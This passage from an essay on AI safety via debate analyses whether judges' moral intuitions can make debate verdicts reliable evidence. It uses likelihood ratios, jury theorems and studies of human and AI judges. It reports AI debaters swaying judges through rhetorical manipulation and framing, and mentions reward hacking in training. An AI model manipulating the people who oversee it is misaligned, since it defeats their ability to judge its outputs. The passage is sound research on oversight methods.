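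A filter can also remove too much. An AI system might learn to reject the belief that humans matter more than animals because that belief grew out of tribal loyalty, and then for the same reason reject the belief that friends and family matter. Dale and Saad therefore prefer systems that change their values too little to systems that change them too much. Responding badly to debunking arguments could make almost any powerful system dangerous, though responding well isn't enough to make a dangerous system safe. Their preference is sensible for safety, but it protects whatever values a system already has, so it isn't a way to find out which values are correct.

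We still need a reason to trust the intuitions that pass through the filter. Kahane points out that a belief that escapes a debunking argument keeps only the support it already had. Suppose debunking arguments remove 40 of a judge's 100 intuitions because they came from biases unrelated to the truth, and 20 of those 40 happened to be true. If the other 60 came from equally unreliable sources that nobody has identified, 30 of them are true, so the judge is right half the time both before and after. If instead 30 of the 60 came from a source that is right nine times out of ten, then 27 of those and 15 of the other 30 are true, and the judge's accuracy rises from 62% to 70%. The filter helps only if some of the intuitions had a reliable source to begin with, and using it doesn't reveal whether any did.

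An intuition that survives determined attempts to debunk it would earn some trust if debaters could find discrediting origins more easily for false intuitions than for true ones. They may not be able to, because they look mainly for beliefs that would have been useful to hold, and a true belief can be as useful as a false one.

### Debaters as a second source

Like the judge, the language models in an AI debate tend to give some moral answers and not others. If the models' tendencies didn't come from human intuitions, they might provide a check on those intuitions. The table shows where the models' tendencies come from.

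| Stage of training | Source of the moral content | What would change the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text | What people have written | Different writing |
| Human feedback | Which answers raters prefer | Different raters or instructions |
| Written principles | A document that developers write and an AI grader applies | A different document |
| Training by debate | Which arguments win | Different judges |

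In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) describes the ethics of present systems as an extension of their designers' ethics, and sometimes of their users'. This probably overstates the designers' influence, since a model also absorbs the views of millions of other writers. But later training seems to matter a good deal. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet often judged the same everyday dilemmas differently, although they had probably learned from much of the same text.

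We can investigate these origins more directly than our own. Developers can retrain a model with one principle changed and see whether its opinion changes too, whereas nobody can rerun human evolution. A debater could then use experimental evidence to support a debunking argument about a model. Dale and Saad expect that a model trained to take debunking seriously may itself question the values it got from humans, since it will know that humans often influence others' values for reasons unrelated to the truth.

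A model's agreement with people on a moral question adds little evidence that they are right, because the model was trained to agree with them and we would expect it to do so even if they were wrong. Two models may also agree because they learned from the same books, from raters with similar instructions, or from each other's output. On factual questions, a common source can still be a good one. Writing about the course of the Nile, for example, draws on the observations of people who saw it. If moral facts are causally inert, they did not influence what people wrote about ethics in this way. Some human moral insight may have gone into that writing, as Huemer would say, in which case models have inherited some of it, but their agreement is no evidence that the writing contains such insight.

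Zgliczyński-Cuber (2025), in *The AI Ethical Resonance Hypothesis*, is more hopeful, and proposes that suitably designed AI systems might find moral patterns that humans can't see. The proposal has some merit, because no person has read more than a small part of what humanity has written about ethics, and a system that had read most of it could notice that distant traditions reached the same conclusion from different premises. It would also have no relatives or tribe to favour. Zgliczyński-Cuber looks for patterns that appear across cultures, are internally coherent, apply to new cases and stay stable over time. But favouring one's own group would do well on all four criteria, because they pick out whatever is widespread and lasting in human morality, including mistakes. Zgliczyński-Cuber acknowledges that systems which learn from human moral judgements may perpetuate human biases.

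Lu argues that to have ethics of its own, an AI system would have to derive its own moral principles, intend to act on them, and revise them when they conflict. Lu compares such a system to game-playing programs. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion with rules people had given it, whereas AlphaGo and its successors learned partly or wholly by playing against themselves, and found strategies that human experts then studied. Lu denies that current language models reason morally, partly because they work by predicting the next token (roughly, the next word). Next-token prediction can't be the whole reason, since Lu credits AlphaGo with insight into Go even though it only calculates its chances of winning.

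AlphaGo could learn something that no human knew because the rules of Go determine who has won, whatever experts think of the moves. Each game therefore gave the program information that didn't come from human opinion. In debate the judge decides who has won, so any new moral principles a debater developed would be ones that judges reward. Even a system with ethics of its own in Lu's sense could therefore be consistently wrong.

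Researchers could try to test a model's independence by removing every argument for impartial concern from its training text and seeing whether it reached the idea anyway. This would be difficult. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could remove even the premises of debunking arguments, because large datasets repeat them so often. Moral assumptions are surely at least as common. If the removal succeeded and the model still reached the idea, this would show that people's other beliefs lead to impartial concern. But it wouldn't show that those beliefs are true, just as deriving a theorem again without seeing the original proof makes an error in the proof less likely but doesn't test the axioms.

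For the same reason, debaters are more useful for their arguments than for their opinions. A judge can check an argument's consistency and facts regardless of where the debater learned it. Each debater is also trying to win for its own side, so what it says isn't even good evidence of what the model would otherwise have answered.

Dale and Saad propose a different arrangement, in which several AI systems form a parliament that can act only when most or all members agree. In a toy version, they suggest adapting three copies of GPT-4 to argue as a utilitarian, a deontologist (who thinks that duties limit what we may do for the sake of good results) and a defender of common-sense morality. Experimenters would show them invented evidence that evolution, for reasons unrelated to moral truth, led people to believe that early death is bad. The three would then vote on whether to kill a human in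 return for a slightly larger budget, and a single vote against would block it. Dale and Saad worry that members who debate before voting might talk each other into the same mistake, so they consider making the members reason separately.

This has a clear advantage as a safety measure, since an argument that persuades a utilitarian may not persuade a deontologist. If all three members agreed about the neighbour and the stranger, we would also learn that the answer doesn't depend on which of the three outlooks we prefer. But people developed all three outlooks partly by testing them against common intuitions about cases, and in this version all three members are copies of one model. A mistake in those intuitions could therefore affect every vote, even if the members never communicated.

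## What a judge's intuitions would need to track

If three copies of one model agree about the stranger and the neighbour, we learn something about the model and perhaps about ethics. How much we learn about ethics depends on how likely the copies would be to agree on that answer if it were wrong. The same is true of a single debate verdict, and we can use probability theory to quantify how much we learn.

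### How much a verdict should change our minds

Suppose the judge sides with Alice, who says that the stranger's suffering matters as much as the neighbour's. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly this verdict supports her claim:

P(verdict for Alice | her claim is true) ÷ P(verdict for Alice | her claim is false)

The vertical bar means "given that". If the ratio is 1, the judge was equally likely to side with Alice whether or not her claim is true, so the verdict is no evidence. A ratio above 1 supports her claim and a ratio below 1 counts against it.

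Doctors reason this way about medical tests. Yeo's *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics* gives the example of a test that comes out positive for 90% of people who have a disease and 30% of people who don't, so the likelihood ratio is 3. If a patient had a 20% chance of having the disease before the test, the odds were 1 to 4. A positive result triples the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%.

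According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. If a judge sides with Alice 90% of the time when she is right and 60% of the time when she is wrong, the ratio is 1.5. It is also 1.5 if the figures are 30% and 20%.

Yeo treats a moral intuition as a kind of test result. Suppose we start out undecided about a claim, and think we would have a 90% chance of finding it intuitive if it were true and a 10% chance if it were false. Finding it intuitive should then make us 90% confident. A debunking argument changes one of these two figures:

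- We learn that we could easily have lacked the intuition even if the claim were true. If the first figure falls from 90% to 50%, our confidence should fall to 83%.
- We learn that we might well have had the intuition even if the claim were false. If the second figure rises from 10% to 50%, our confidence should fall to 64%.

Both figures changed by the same amount, but the second change lowered our confidence in the claim more. Yeo proves that this holds whenever the intuition initially supported the claim. If the two figures become equal, our confidence returns to 50%. Someone who never gave the intuition any weight has no reason to change their mind when they hear the debunking argument.

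Some statisticians would object to all of these figures. They accept a likelihood only if the hypothesis itself implies one. For example, the hypothesis that a coin has a 65% chance of landing heads implies how likely heads is. Alice's claim doesn't imply how often judges will agree with it. We get a likelihood only by adding an assumption about how judges' opinions relate to moral truth, and the reliability challenge is a demand to defend that assumption.

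### Claims that could not have been false

The second half of the ratio concerns what the judge would have decided if Alice's claim were false. Most realists think a true basic moral principle could not have been false, so if Alice's claim is one, the question seems pointless. Dogramaci complains that when people ask what evolution would have led us to believe if the moral facts had been different, they are asking about impossible situations, from which we can't expect to learn anything.

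But we can be unsure about things that could not have been otherwise. Suppose a student wonders whether 391 is prime, and a friend says it isn't. The friend is right, and 391 could not have been prime, because it is 17 × 23. But for all the student knows, it might be. How much the student should trust the answer depends on how often the friend says "not prime" about numbers of that size that aren't prime, compared with those that are. If the friend says it about every number of that size, the student has learned nothing from the answer, even though it is necessarily true.

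We should read the likelihood ratio for moral claims in the same way. "If her claim is false" describes something that may be true for all we know, rather than a way the world could have been. Yeo also reads the probabilities this way, as the degrees of belief that are reasonable for someone uncertain about morality.

This reading removes an advantage that realists had under Clarke-Doane and Baras's principle. A belief in a necessary truth is trivially sensitive, however the person came to hold it. The friend's answer about 391 is trivially sensitive too, but it may still be worthless to the student. To learn from a verdict, someone needs a ratio above 1, and the necessity of moral principles doesn't supply one.

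The student can test the friend on a hundred other numbers and check the answers by division, but we can't check a judge's answers to contested moral questions that way.

### A simple model of judge and debate

A small model shows how the judge's reliability and the quality of the debate combine. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the figures. It makes these assumptions:

- The question has two possible answers, and we start out undecided between them.
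- The judge's intuition about the leaf claim favours the right answer with probability *r*.
- The verdict agrees with that intuition with probability *d*, whether or not the intuition is right.

A verdict can be right in two ways. Either the intuition was right and the verdict followed it, or the intuition was wrong and the verdict departed from it. So the probability of a right verdict is:

*rd* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *d*)

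In 100 debates with *r* = 0.7 and *d* = 0.9, the judge's intuition is right in 70, and the verdict follows it in 63 of those. The intuition is wrong in the other 30, and the verdict departs from it in 3 of those. That makes 66 right verdicts and 34 wrong ones, so the likelihood ratio is 66 ÷ 34, or about 1.9. The table gives other cases.

| *r* | *d* | Chance that the verdict is right | Likelihood ratio |
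|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 82% | 4.6 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 70% | 2.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 66% | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | Any value | 50% | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 42% | 0.72 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 40% | 0.67 |

We can rearrange the formula to see why the numbers behave this way:

chance of a right verdict − ½ = 2(*r* − ½)(*d* − ½)

The left side is the verdict's advantage over a coin toss. If *r* is 0.5, the right side is zero however much the debate improves. If *r* is below 0.5, a more faithful debate makes the verdict worse, which is why accuracy falls from 42% to 40% in the last two rows. So the model has a threshold at *r* = 0.5, of the kind suggested in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*.

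A judge who is wrong more often than right is still informative in a sense, because we could believe the opposite of whatever the judge decides. Yeo calls this cold comfort. To do this, we would have to know that *r* was below one half, and if we knew that much about which moral intuitions were right, we would hardly need the judge.

The third assumption is the doubtful one. A good debate should change the judge's mind more often when the first intuition was wrong. Suppose the verdict follows right intuitions 90% of the time but wrong ones only 60% of the time. If *r* = 0.7, then out of 100 verdicts, 63 are right because the judge kept a right intuition and 12 are right because the judge abandoned a wrong one. That makes 75% of verdicts right, compared with 70% for the judge unaided. This improvement requires something other than the first intuition to favour the right answer.

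### What argument can add

A theorem in information theory, the data-processing inequality, limits where the improvement could come from. It uses Claude Shannon's measure of how much one thing tells us about another. Suppose a verdict depends on some inputs, and once we know the inputs, the verdict tells us nothing more about the moral truth. Then:

information in the verdict about the moral truth ≤ information in the inputs about the moral truth

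A perfectly reliable answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit of information if we were undecided beforehand. In the model, an intuition with *r* = 0.7 carries about 0.12 bits, and the verdict after a debate with *d* = 0.9 carries about 0.08. If *r* = 0.5, neither carries any. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to information theory, summarises the theorem as the rule that information shrinks unless another source is added.

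A debate can also give the judge information that doesn't come from their intuitions. The judge may start out thinking that a relief organisation wastes its money and learn from Alice that it doesn't, which bears on whether a donor ought to give to it. Debates on practical questions can therefore be much more accurate than the judge's first reaction. But facts about relief organisations don't help answer whether distance matters in itself. For that question, the remaining inputs are mostly moral intuitions, some from the judge and others that reach the debaters through what people have written.

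Another limit of the theorem is more favourable to debate. Shannon's measure assumes that whoever receives the information can work out everything it implies. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code. By Shannon's measure, the messages already contain the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decode them. To everyone else they are almost useless until somebody breaks the code. Xu and colleagues therefore measure how much better a limited observer can predict something with a message than without it. On this measure, computation such as decoding can create usable information.

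Mathematics works in a similar way. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that mathematicians get new knowledge by reasoning from axioms, without new outside information. They also mention AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo that started with only the rules.

A judge is a limited observer too. They may accept both that equal pains matter equally and that moving a child abroad doesn't change her pain, but never have connected the two. When Alice connects them, the judge learns something they could have worked out but hadn't. For a judge whose moral beliefs are mostly true, a series of such steps could be very valuable.

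Debate can't help a judge find the moral truth if the judge's starting beliefs have no connection with it. Xu and colleagues prove that if two things are statistically independent, neither contains any usable information about the other, however much computing power the observer has. Processing one of them can't change this, because the result is also independent of the other. Finzi and colleagues warn that their measure, epiplexity, captures how much structure an observer can learn from some data, but not whether that structure is relevant to a given task. Debaters could draw an elaborate and surprising moral theory out of a judge's intuitions, but its richness would not be evidence that it was true.

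### Adding more judges

If one verdict is weak evidence, we might collect many. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that this can work when voters choose between two answers, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the theorem's premises: each voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are. If these premises hold, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches 100%.

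The majority of 101 judges is right about 98% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

The theorem applies only if there is a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote, and the evidential reading provides one. Someone who thinks moral facts depend on a society's attitudes can also use the theorem, as long as those attitudes were in place before the vote.

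Independence is much harder to get. Judges who never meet and vote in secret don't influence each other, but their errors may still be correlated because they share a language, a set of concepts, misleading evidence or some other source of error.

Suppose a shared influence misleads all the judges on the same 40% of questions, and every judge is right about the rest. Each judge is still right 60% of the time. But a panel of 101 would always vote unanimously, so the majority would also be right only 60% of the time, and adding more judges would not help.

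A weaker influence can even make a large group worse than a single judge. Suppose the influence affects 40% of questions, and each judge has a 40% chance of being right on those and a 90% chance on the rest. A single judge is then right 70% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4). The majority vote of a very large group is almost always wrong on the affected questions and almost always right on the rest, so its accuracy is close to 60%.

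*Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a group grows, the majority's chance of being wrong approaches the probability that shared influences leave each voter more likely to be wrong than right. If those influences only add noise and never make voters more likely to be wrong than right, the majority's chance of being wrong approaches zero, though more slowly than it would with independent voters. But even mild correlation makes extra votes less informative. With a correlation of 0.1 between voters, a thousand votes are about as informative as ten independent ones.

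AI judges seem to have a serious form of this problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven developers on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the main set of 1,000 questions, a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have been right about 94% of the time. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Kohli estimates that the nine votes contained about as much information as two independent ones. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered little of the loss.

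Choosing models from different companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one, although mixing leading commercial models with openly available ones helped somewhat. Developers can also change how large a majority they require. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) describes a model, fitted to the votes of 28 language models, that sets the threshold according to how bad it would be to accept a false answer or reject a true one. To fit such a model, researchers need questions with known answers.

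Kohli counted an answer as correct if it was the most common one among 100 human annotators. This is reasonable for questions about what a sentence implies, but in ethics it would hide every mistake that most people make, and those are the mistakes that a shared evolutionary history would produce. Judges from very different cultures might make independent errors about diet or dress, but they all descend from ancestors who favoured their own children, so they could share any moral errors that result from that.

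### Natural features and basic principles

So a verdict is evidence only if *r* is above one half for the leaf claim in question. If moral facts have no effects, we need to know how an intuition could be right more often than chance.

A judge can get moral cases right without detecting moral facts themselves. Realists generally agree that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If one act is wrong and another isn't, they must also differ in some natural respect, such as whether they hurt somebody or broke a promise. Basic moral principles determine which natural features matter and how much. A judge who notices the relevant features and gives them the same weight as the true principles do will therefore get every case right.

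The correct postage for a parcel depends on its weight and destination, according to a table of charges. A post office clerk weighs the parcel, reads the address and applies the table from memory, without having to perceive the postage as a further property of the parcel. But a clerk who had memorised last year's table would respond to every change in weight just as carefully and charge the wrong amount each time. The clerk can't discover this mistake by weighing the parcel or reading the address, because nothing about the parcel depends on which table is in force.

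The judge's intuitions therefore have to track natural features, so that the judge would respond differently if the pain were worse or the promise had never been made. They also have to give those features the weight they have under the true principles. This second requirement isn't really tracking, because basic principles never change, so the judge's responses can't vary with them.

Perception and testimony can explain the first ability. Pain makes people cry out, other people hear them, and a judge can learn to recognise suffering and its causes. In a debate the judge relies on the debaters' descriptions, but can check many of them. Even realists who think moral facts have no effects can accept this, since pain and promises do have effects.

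The reliability challenge applies to the second ability, but Dogramaci argues that this ability needs no special explanation. He imagines creatures who survive only if they get into a cave with a boulder across its entrance. In one version, the boulder moves whenever a creature says "open sesame". In the other, the boulder carries a traffic light, and the creature has to name the colour that is showing. Creatures in the second version need some way of detecting colours, but those in the first can simply be born saying "open sesame", and evolution will favour the ones who are.

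Dogramaci compares perception to the traffic light and basic moral beliefs to "open sesame". Since basic moral principles are the same everywhere and always, a creature can be born believing them and need to detect only ordinary facts, such as which children are its own. He concludes that evolution can explain reliable moral belief as well as it explains reliable perception.

This shows convincingly that a belief can be reliably right without responding to the fact that makes it true. It is less clear that evolution would favour true moral beliefs. In the story, the right words are whichever ones open the cave, and Dogramaci thinks any plausible theory of meaning will connect success and accuracy in roughly this way. But Darwin's bee-people believe they ought to kill their brothers, and this belief helps their hives survive, so by the same reasoning it seems to be accurate. Dogramaci could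 reply that their word "ought" has a different meaning from ours, but then we would have to ask which meaning should guide action.

Dogramaci admits that his explanation is circular, but argues that any explanation of why perception is reliable is circular in the same way. He tries to account only for beliefs that nearly everyone shares, such as that life and health are good. He doesn't try to explain why utilitarians would be more reliable than Kantians, or the reverse. Judges will rarely have to decide questions like whether health is good, because skilled debaters will rarely contest them.

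### Two judges who notice everything

In the debate about the stranger and the neighbour, the relevant features might include how much each person suffers, how far away they are and how they are related to the person who could help. Imagine two judges who perceive all these features perfectly. The first counts everyone's pain equally, while the second counts a neighbour's pain double. They consider three cases, with pain rated from 0 to 10.

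| Stranger's pain | Neighbour's pain | First judge thinks more important | Second judge thinks more important |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | The neighbour's | The neighbour's |
| 6 | 4 | The stranger's | The neighbour's |
| 9 | 4 | The stranger's | The stranger's |

Both judges change their answer when the stranger's pain gets bad enough. They disagree only when the stranger's pain is worse than the neighbour's but less than twice as bad. If every combination of pains were equally common, they would agree in three quarters of cases. So if either judge has the right principle, the other would still get those cases right.

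A good record on cases is therefore weak evidence that a judge has the principle right. Alice and Bob can agree on the first and third cases in the table and will ask the judge about the second, or directly about the claim that a neighbour's pain counts for no more than a stranger's. One judge is certain to get that claim right and the other is certain to get it wrong. If we don't know which kind of judge we have, and have no reason to think that either is more likely, *r* for us is one half, even though both judges would have scored well on an ordinary set of cases.

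Neither judge could settle the matter by observation. More accurate information about the stranger's pain would change the numbers in the table, but each judge would apply the same weights as before.

The example assumes that morality consists of principles with fixed weights. Philosophers called particularists deny this and think a feature can count in different ways in different situations. If they are right, the difficulty arises case by case. Even if a judge perceived everything about a situation, we would still have to explain why the judge's sense of what matters in it was right.

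### Where a value for *r* could come from

Someone with no idea whether a judge's intuitions about a contested principle tend to be right might set *r* at 0.5, which makes the verdict worthless as evidence. But few people are that undecided about the reliability challenge. Suppose we think there is an even chance that some realist reply succeeds and gives these intuitions an *r* of 0.8, and an even chance that they have no connection with the truth, so that *r* is 0.5. As long as these doubts about the judge don't depend on which answer is right, we can use the average, 0.65. If *d* is 0.9, the verdict has a 62% chance of being right.

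That is weak evidence, but a person could reasonably act on it if nothing else separated the options. More judges would help only up to a point, because they would all be reliable or unreliable together. By the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formula, even a huge majority would be right at most 75% of the time, because it would always be right if the realist reply succeeds but right only half the time if it doesn't.

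Intuitions could also be worse than chance. If selection favoured loyalty to one's own group and such loyalty is a moral mistake, many intuitions about outsiders will be systematically wrong. If we give equal weight to reliabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, the verdict's chance of being right falls to about 53%. The result therefore depends heavily on how likely we think it is that our intuitions mislead us, and moral realism doesn't settle that.

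A third factor could justify a value of *r* above one half, at least for claims close to its moral premise. Yeo points out that critics can accept such a connection and still argue that it is too weak to support much confidence. Arguing about how strong the connection is seems more useful than arguing about whether it exists, because both sides would have to say how large they think *r* is and for which claims.

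Realists could instead start out highly confident in the moral claim itself. Someone who is already 95% sure that the stranger's suffering matters equally will remain confident after almost any verdict. But the debate contributes very little to that confidence, and someone who starts out 95% sure of Bob's view would remain just as confident in it.

General reliability in Schechter's sense doesn't give us the number we need either, which is the one for claims that remain in dispute after a good debate. People can be right about the badness of suffering and much else, and still do no better than chance on those claims.

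Evidence about how judges think could be more useful than evidence about how humans evolved. Yeo adopts the philosopher O'Neill's argument that once we know how reliable the immediate psychological causes of a belief are, learning about its distant evolutionary causes adds nothing. If experiments showed that a judge's opinion about the neighbour changed with the order of the speeches, we could lower *d* or *r* without any theory about our ancestors, and we shouldn't lower it again because of the evolutionary reasons for that effect.

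Experiments of this kind are better at lowering our estimate of *r* than at raising it. They can show that an intuition responds to something both debaters agree is irrelevant. If it passes every such test, we know it responds to features like pain, distance and friendship, but we still have to decide how much each ought to count. Researchers could estimate *r* directly only by comparing judges' answers with moral answers they already knew to be correct.

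## Testing judges without known moral answers

Researchers can score a judge's accuracy only on questions they know the answers to, but people want debate mostly for questions without known answers. Irving and Askell described this difficulty in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. Developers with a source of correct answers could train AI systems on it directly instead of using debate, but without one they can't tell whether a debate reached the right answer.

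Sometimes the answer turns up later, as when a forecast comes true or someone finds a proof. It is hard to see how anything similar could settle whether a neighbour's suffering matters more than a stranger's.

### Starting with checkable questions

Irving and Askell plan to start with questions whose answers the experimenters know but the judge doesn't, then move towards harder questions that involve values. Such an experiment is informative only if the false answer is plausible and the debaters know more than the judge. Irving and Askell worry most that an experiment could make debate look better than it is. For example, people who play the dishonest debater may be worse at lying than an AI system trained to win.

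They had already held a few informal debates between experts in theoretical computer science. In one, a layperson sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. Another was about how fast a quantum computer could solve a standard logic problem, and judges could ask questions throughout. Nobody had proved an answer, but both debaters held the same opinion, and one of them argued against it. Every judge identified the liar. So judges can sometimes tell when an expert is arguing against an opinion that both experts share, but that opinion could still have been wrong. A debate between two moral philosophers who agreed would have the same limit.

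The plan works only if skill at judging transfers from questions with known answers to questions without them. Expert knowledge of one field often doesn't carry over to another, but Irving and Askell think the ability to evaluate arguments might.

### People judging factual claims

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. One pair concerned whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each. A human judge chose a statement, read the debate and chose again. About half the judges started with a general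 belief that favoured the false statement, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Other judges questioned a single AI adviser that argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Their accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. The study collected 507 human judgements across five experiments.

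The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but it may overstate debate's effect. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, and people who guess unluckily the first time tend to do better the second time. The gap between the two groups at the end was about nine points. More than four in ten judges still chose the false statement after reading a debate.

When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of small groups of judges and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Confident judges were right more often, and those who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time. The researchers could check this only because they knew the answers. On a moral question, we would have to assume that confidence and accuracy are related in the same way.

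In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judgments about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had firm views. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. Among judges who started with the right answer, only about half kept it when the adviser argued for the wrong one.

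Debate improved both belief groups' accuracy by about seven percentage points. This is encouraging, but the groups started with similar accuracy (64.2% for mainstream judges and 62.0% for sceptics), so their general outlook hardly affected how well they judged particular claims. A moral outlook can matter much more. If one person thinks that ties between neighbours affect how much suffering matters and another thinks they don't, they will start with opposite answers about the neighbour, and one would have to change their mind for both to be right.

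The debaters in this study could also cite published sources, and they most often persuaded judges by presenting conflicting evidence. Alice would have no such evidence for the claim that distance doesn't matter in itself.

### When presentation changes the verdict

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used detective stories in which the experimenters knew the culprit. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used rhetorical manipulation. That side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the experiment could separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right.

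Each of 369 people judged one debate. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side using manipulation (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), although the evidence in the story was the same. The researchers had told the debaters to manipulate, and had kept only versions that had already swayed at least one AI model. The result shows that people are susceptible to manipulation, but not how often debaters would discover such methods on their own, though training that rewards only winning would encourage this.

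The 88 judges who correctly identified the manipulating side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who gave explanations. Directing judges' attention to such evidence might help, although people who look for it may already be better judges. A judge in a moral debate could also learn to notice manipulation, but would have no physical evidence to turn to when the dispute reached a moral leaf claim.

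A rule against false statements wouldn't remove the problem. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the framing of truthful evidence can affect how a judge interprets it. Alice could describe a child ten thousand miles away by name or as one of several million people in need. Both descriptions might be true, but a judge might respond to them quite differently.

### AI systems as judges

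Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to AI judges, with mixed results. The table compares some of these results with those of the human judges.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the AI judges in the table, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to learn from a debate.

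In another experiment, the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief about each subject. Debate barely changed its overall accuracy but moved it slightly further towards the belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when the belief was false. Other models behaved differently; Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, improved from 3.5% to 20.2% when given false beliefs.

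Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a partial explanation of why debate helps some AI judges and not others in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They used programming problems and logic puzzles, whose answers a computer can check. One copy of a strong model proposed an answer, another copy endorsed or criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the judge did better when it heard both the proposer and the critic than when it heard only the proposer. In those three, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it.

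Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues say they haven't shown that it holds for questions that are harder to check. They suggest that before using debate, developers test whether the critic beats the judge and whether the judge will verify the critic's claims. Developers can't test whether the critic beats the judge on moral questions without an answer key. They could observe whether a judge tries to verify a moral leaf claim, but the judge could only check it against other moral beliefs.

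Experiments also disagree about whether longer debates help. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made no measurable difference once the judge had seen the first criticism. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that an extra turn helped during training when researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, but gave no advantage with an ordinary judge.

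Changing the task may help more than adding turns. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models work together to find the exact point on which they disagreed. Non-expert AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method, compared with 49.2% after standard debate. If Alice and Bob used it, they might reach their leaf claim faster and state it more fairly, but the judge would still have to decide whether the claim was true.

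### From factual questions to moral ones

Carro and colleagues ran a small test of transfer, in which some judges read a debate about one statement and then answered a different question on the same subject. For example, a judge who had read about US policy on supersonic aircraft might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as judges who answered the question they had read about. The researchers think this suggests that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. But the 58.4% wasn't statistically distinguishable from guessing, and the data are also consistent with a difference of more than ten percentage points between the two groups.

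This experiment tested whether a corrected belief spreads to related questions. To test whether judging skill transfers between fields, researchers would need to have the same people judge debates in several fields and check whether those who did well in one also did well in the others. Carro et al. and Liu et al. had each participant judge only one debate. Rahman et al. had people judge several, but all were about COVID-19.

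Suppose the experiment showed that good judges of debates about aircraft were also good judges of debates about medicine, law and history. We could then expect them to be better than most people at following a moral argument, noticing a contradiction and discounting rhetoric. These skills would improve their verdicts on many practical questions. But all four fields test only whether judges can work out facts from evidence that the facts helped to produce. They don't test whether judges' intuitions give each moral consideration its correct weight, which is what judges need to settle a moral leaf claim.

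Irving and Askell suggest settling for comparative results. Even if an experiment made us 90% confident that a form of debate favours the truth, that result might not hold for advanced AI systems. A finding that one form is reliably better than another may be more likely to carry over. This seems right for features such as letting the judge ask questions. But a form of debate that works better for facts could work worse for ethics if it made judges follow mistaken moral intuitions more closely.

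### Debating moral dilemmas

Several of the same researchers had earlier tested debate directly on moral questions in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They collected 250 moral dilemmas and 50 questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. One dilemma is whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. In another, someone who has promised to drive a brother home from hospital gets a last-minute ticket to a concert.

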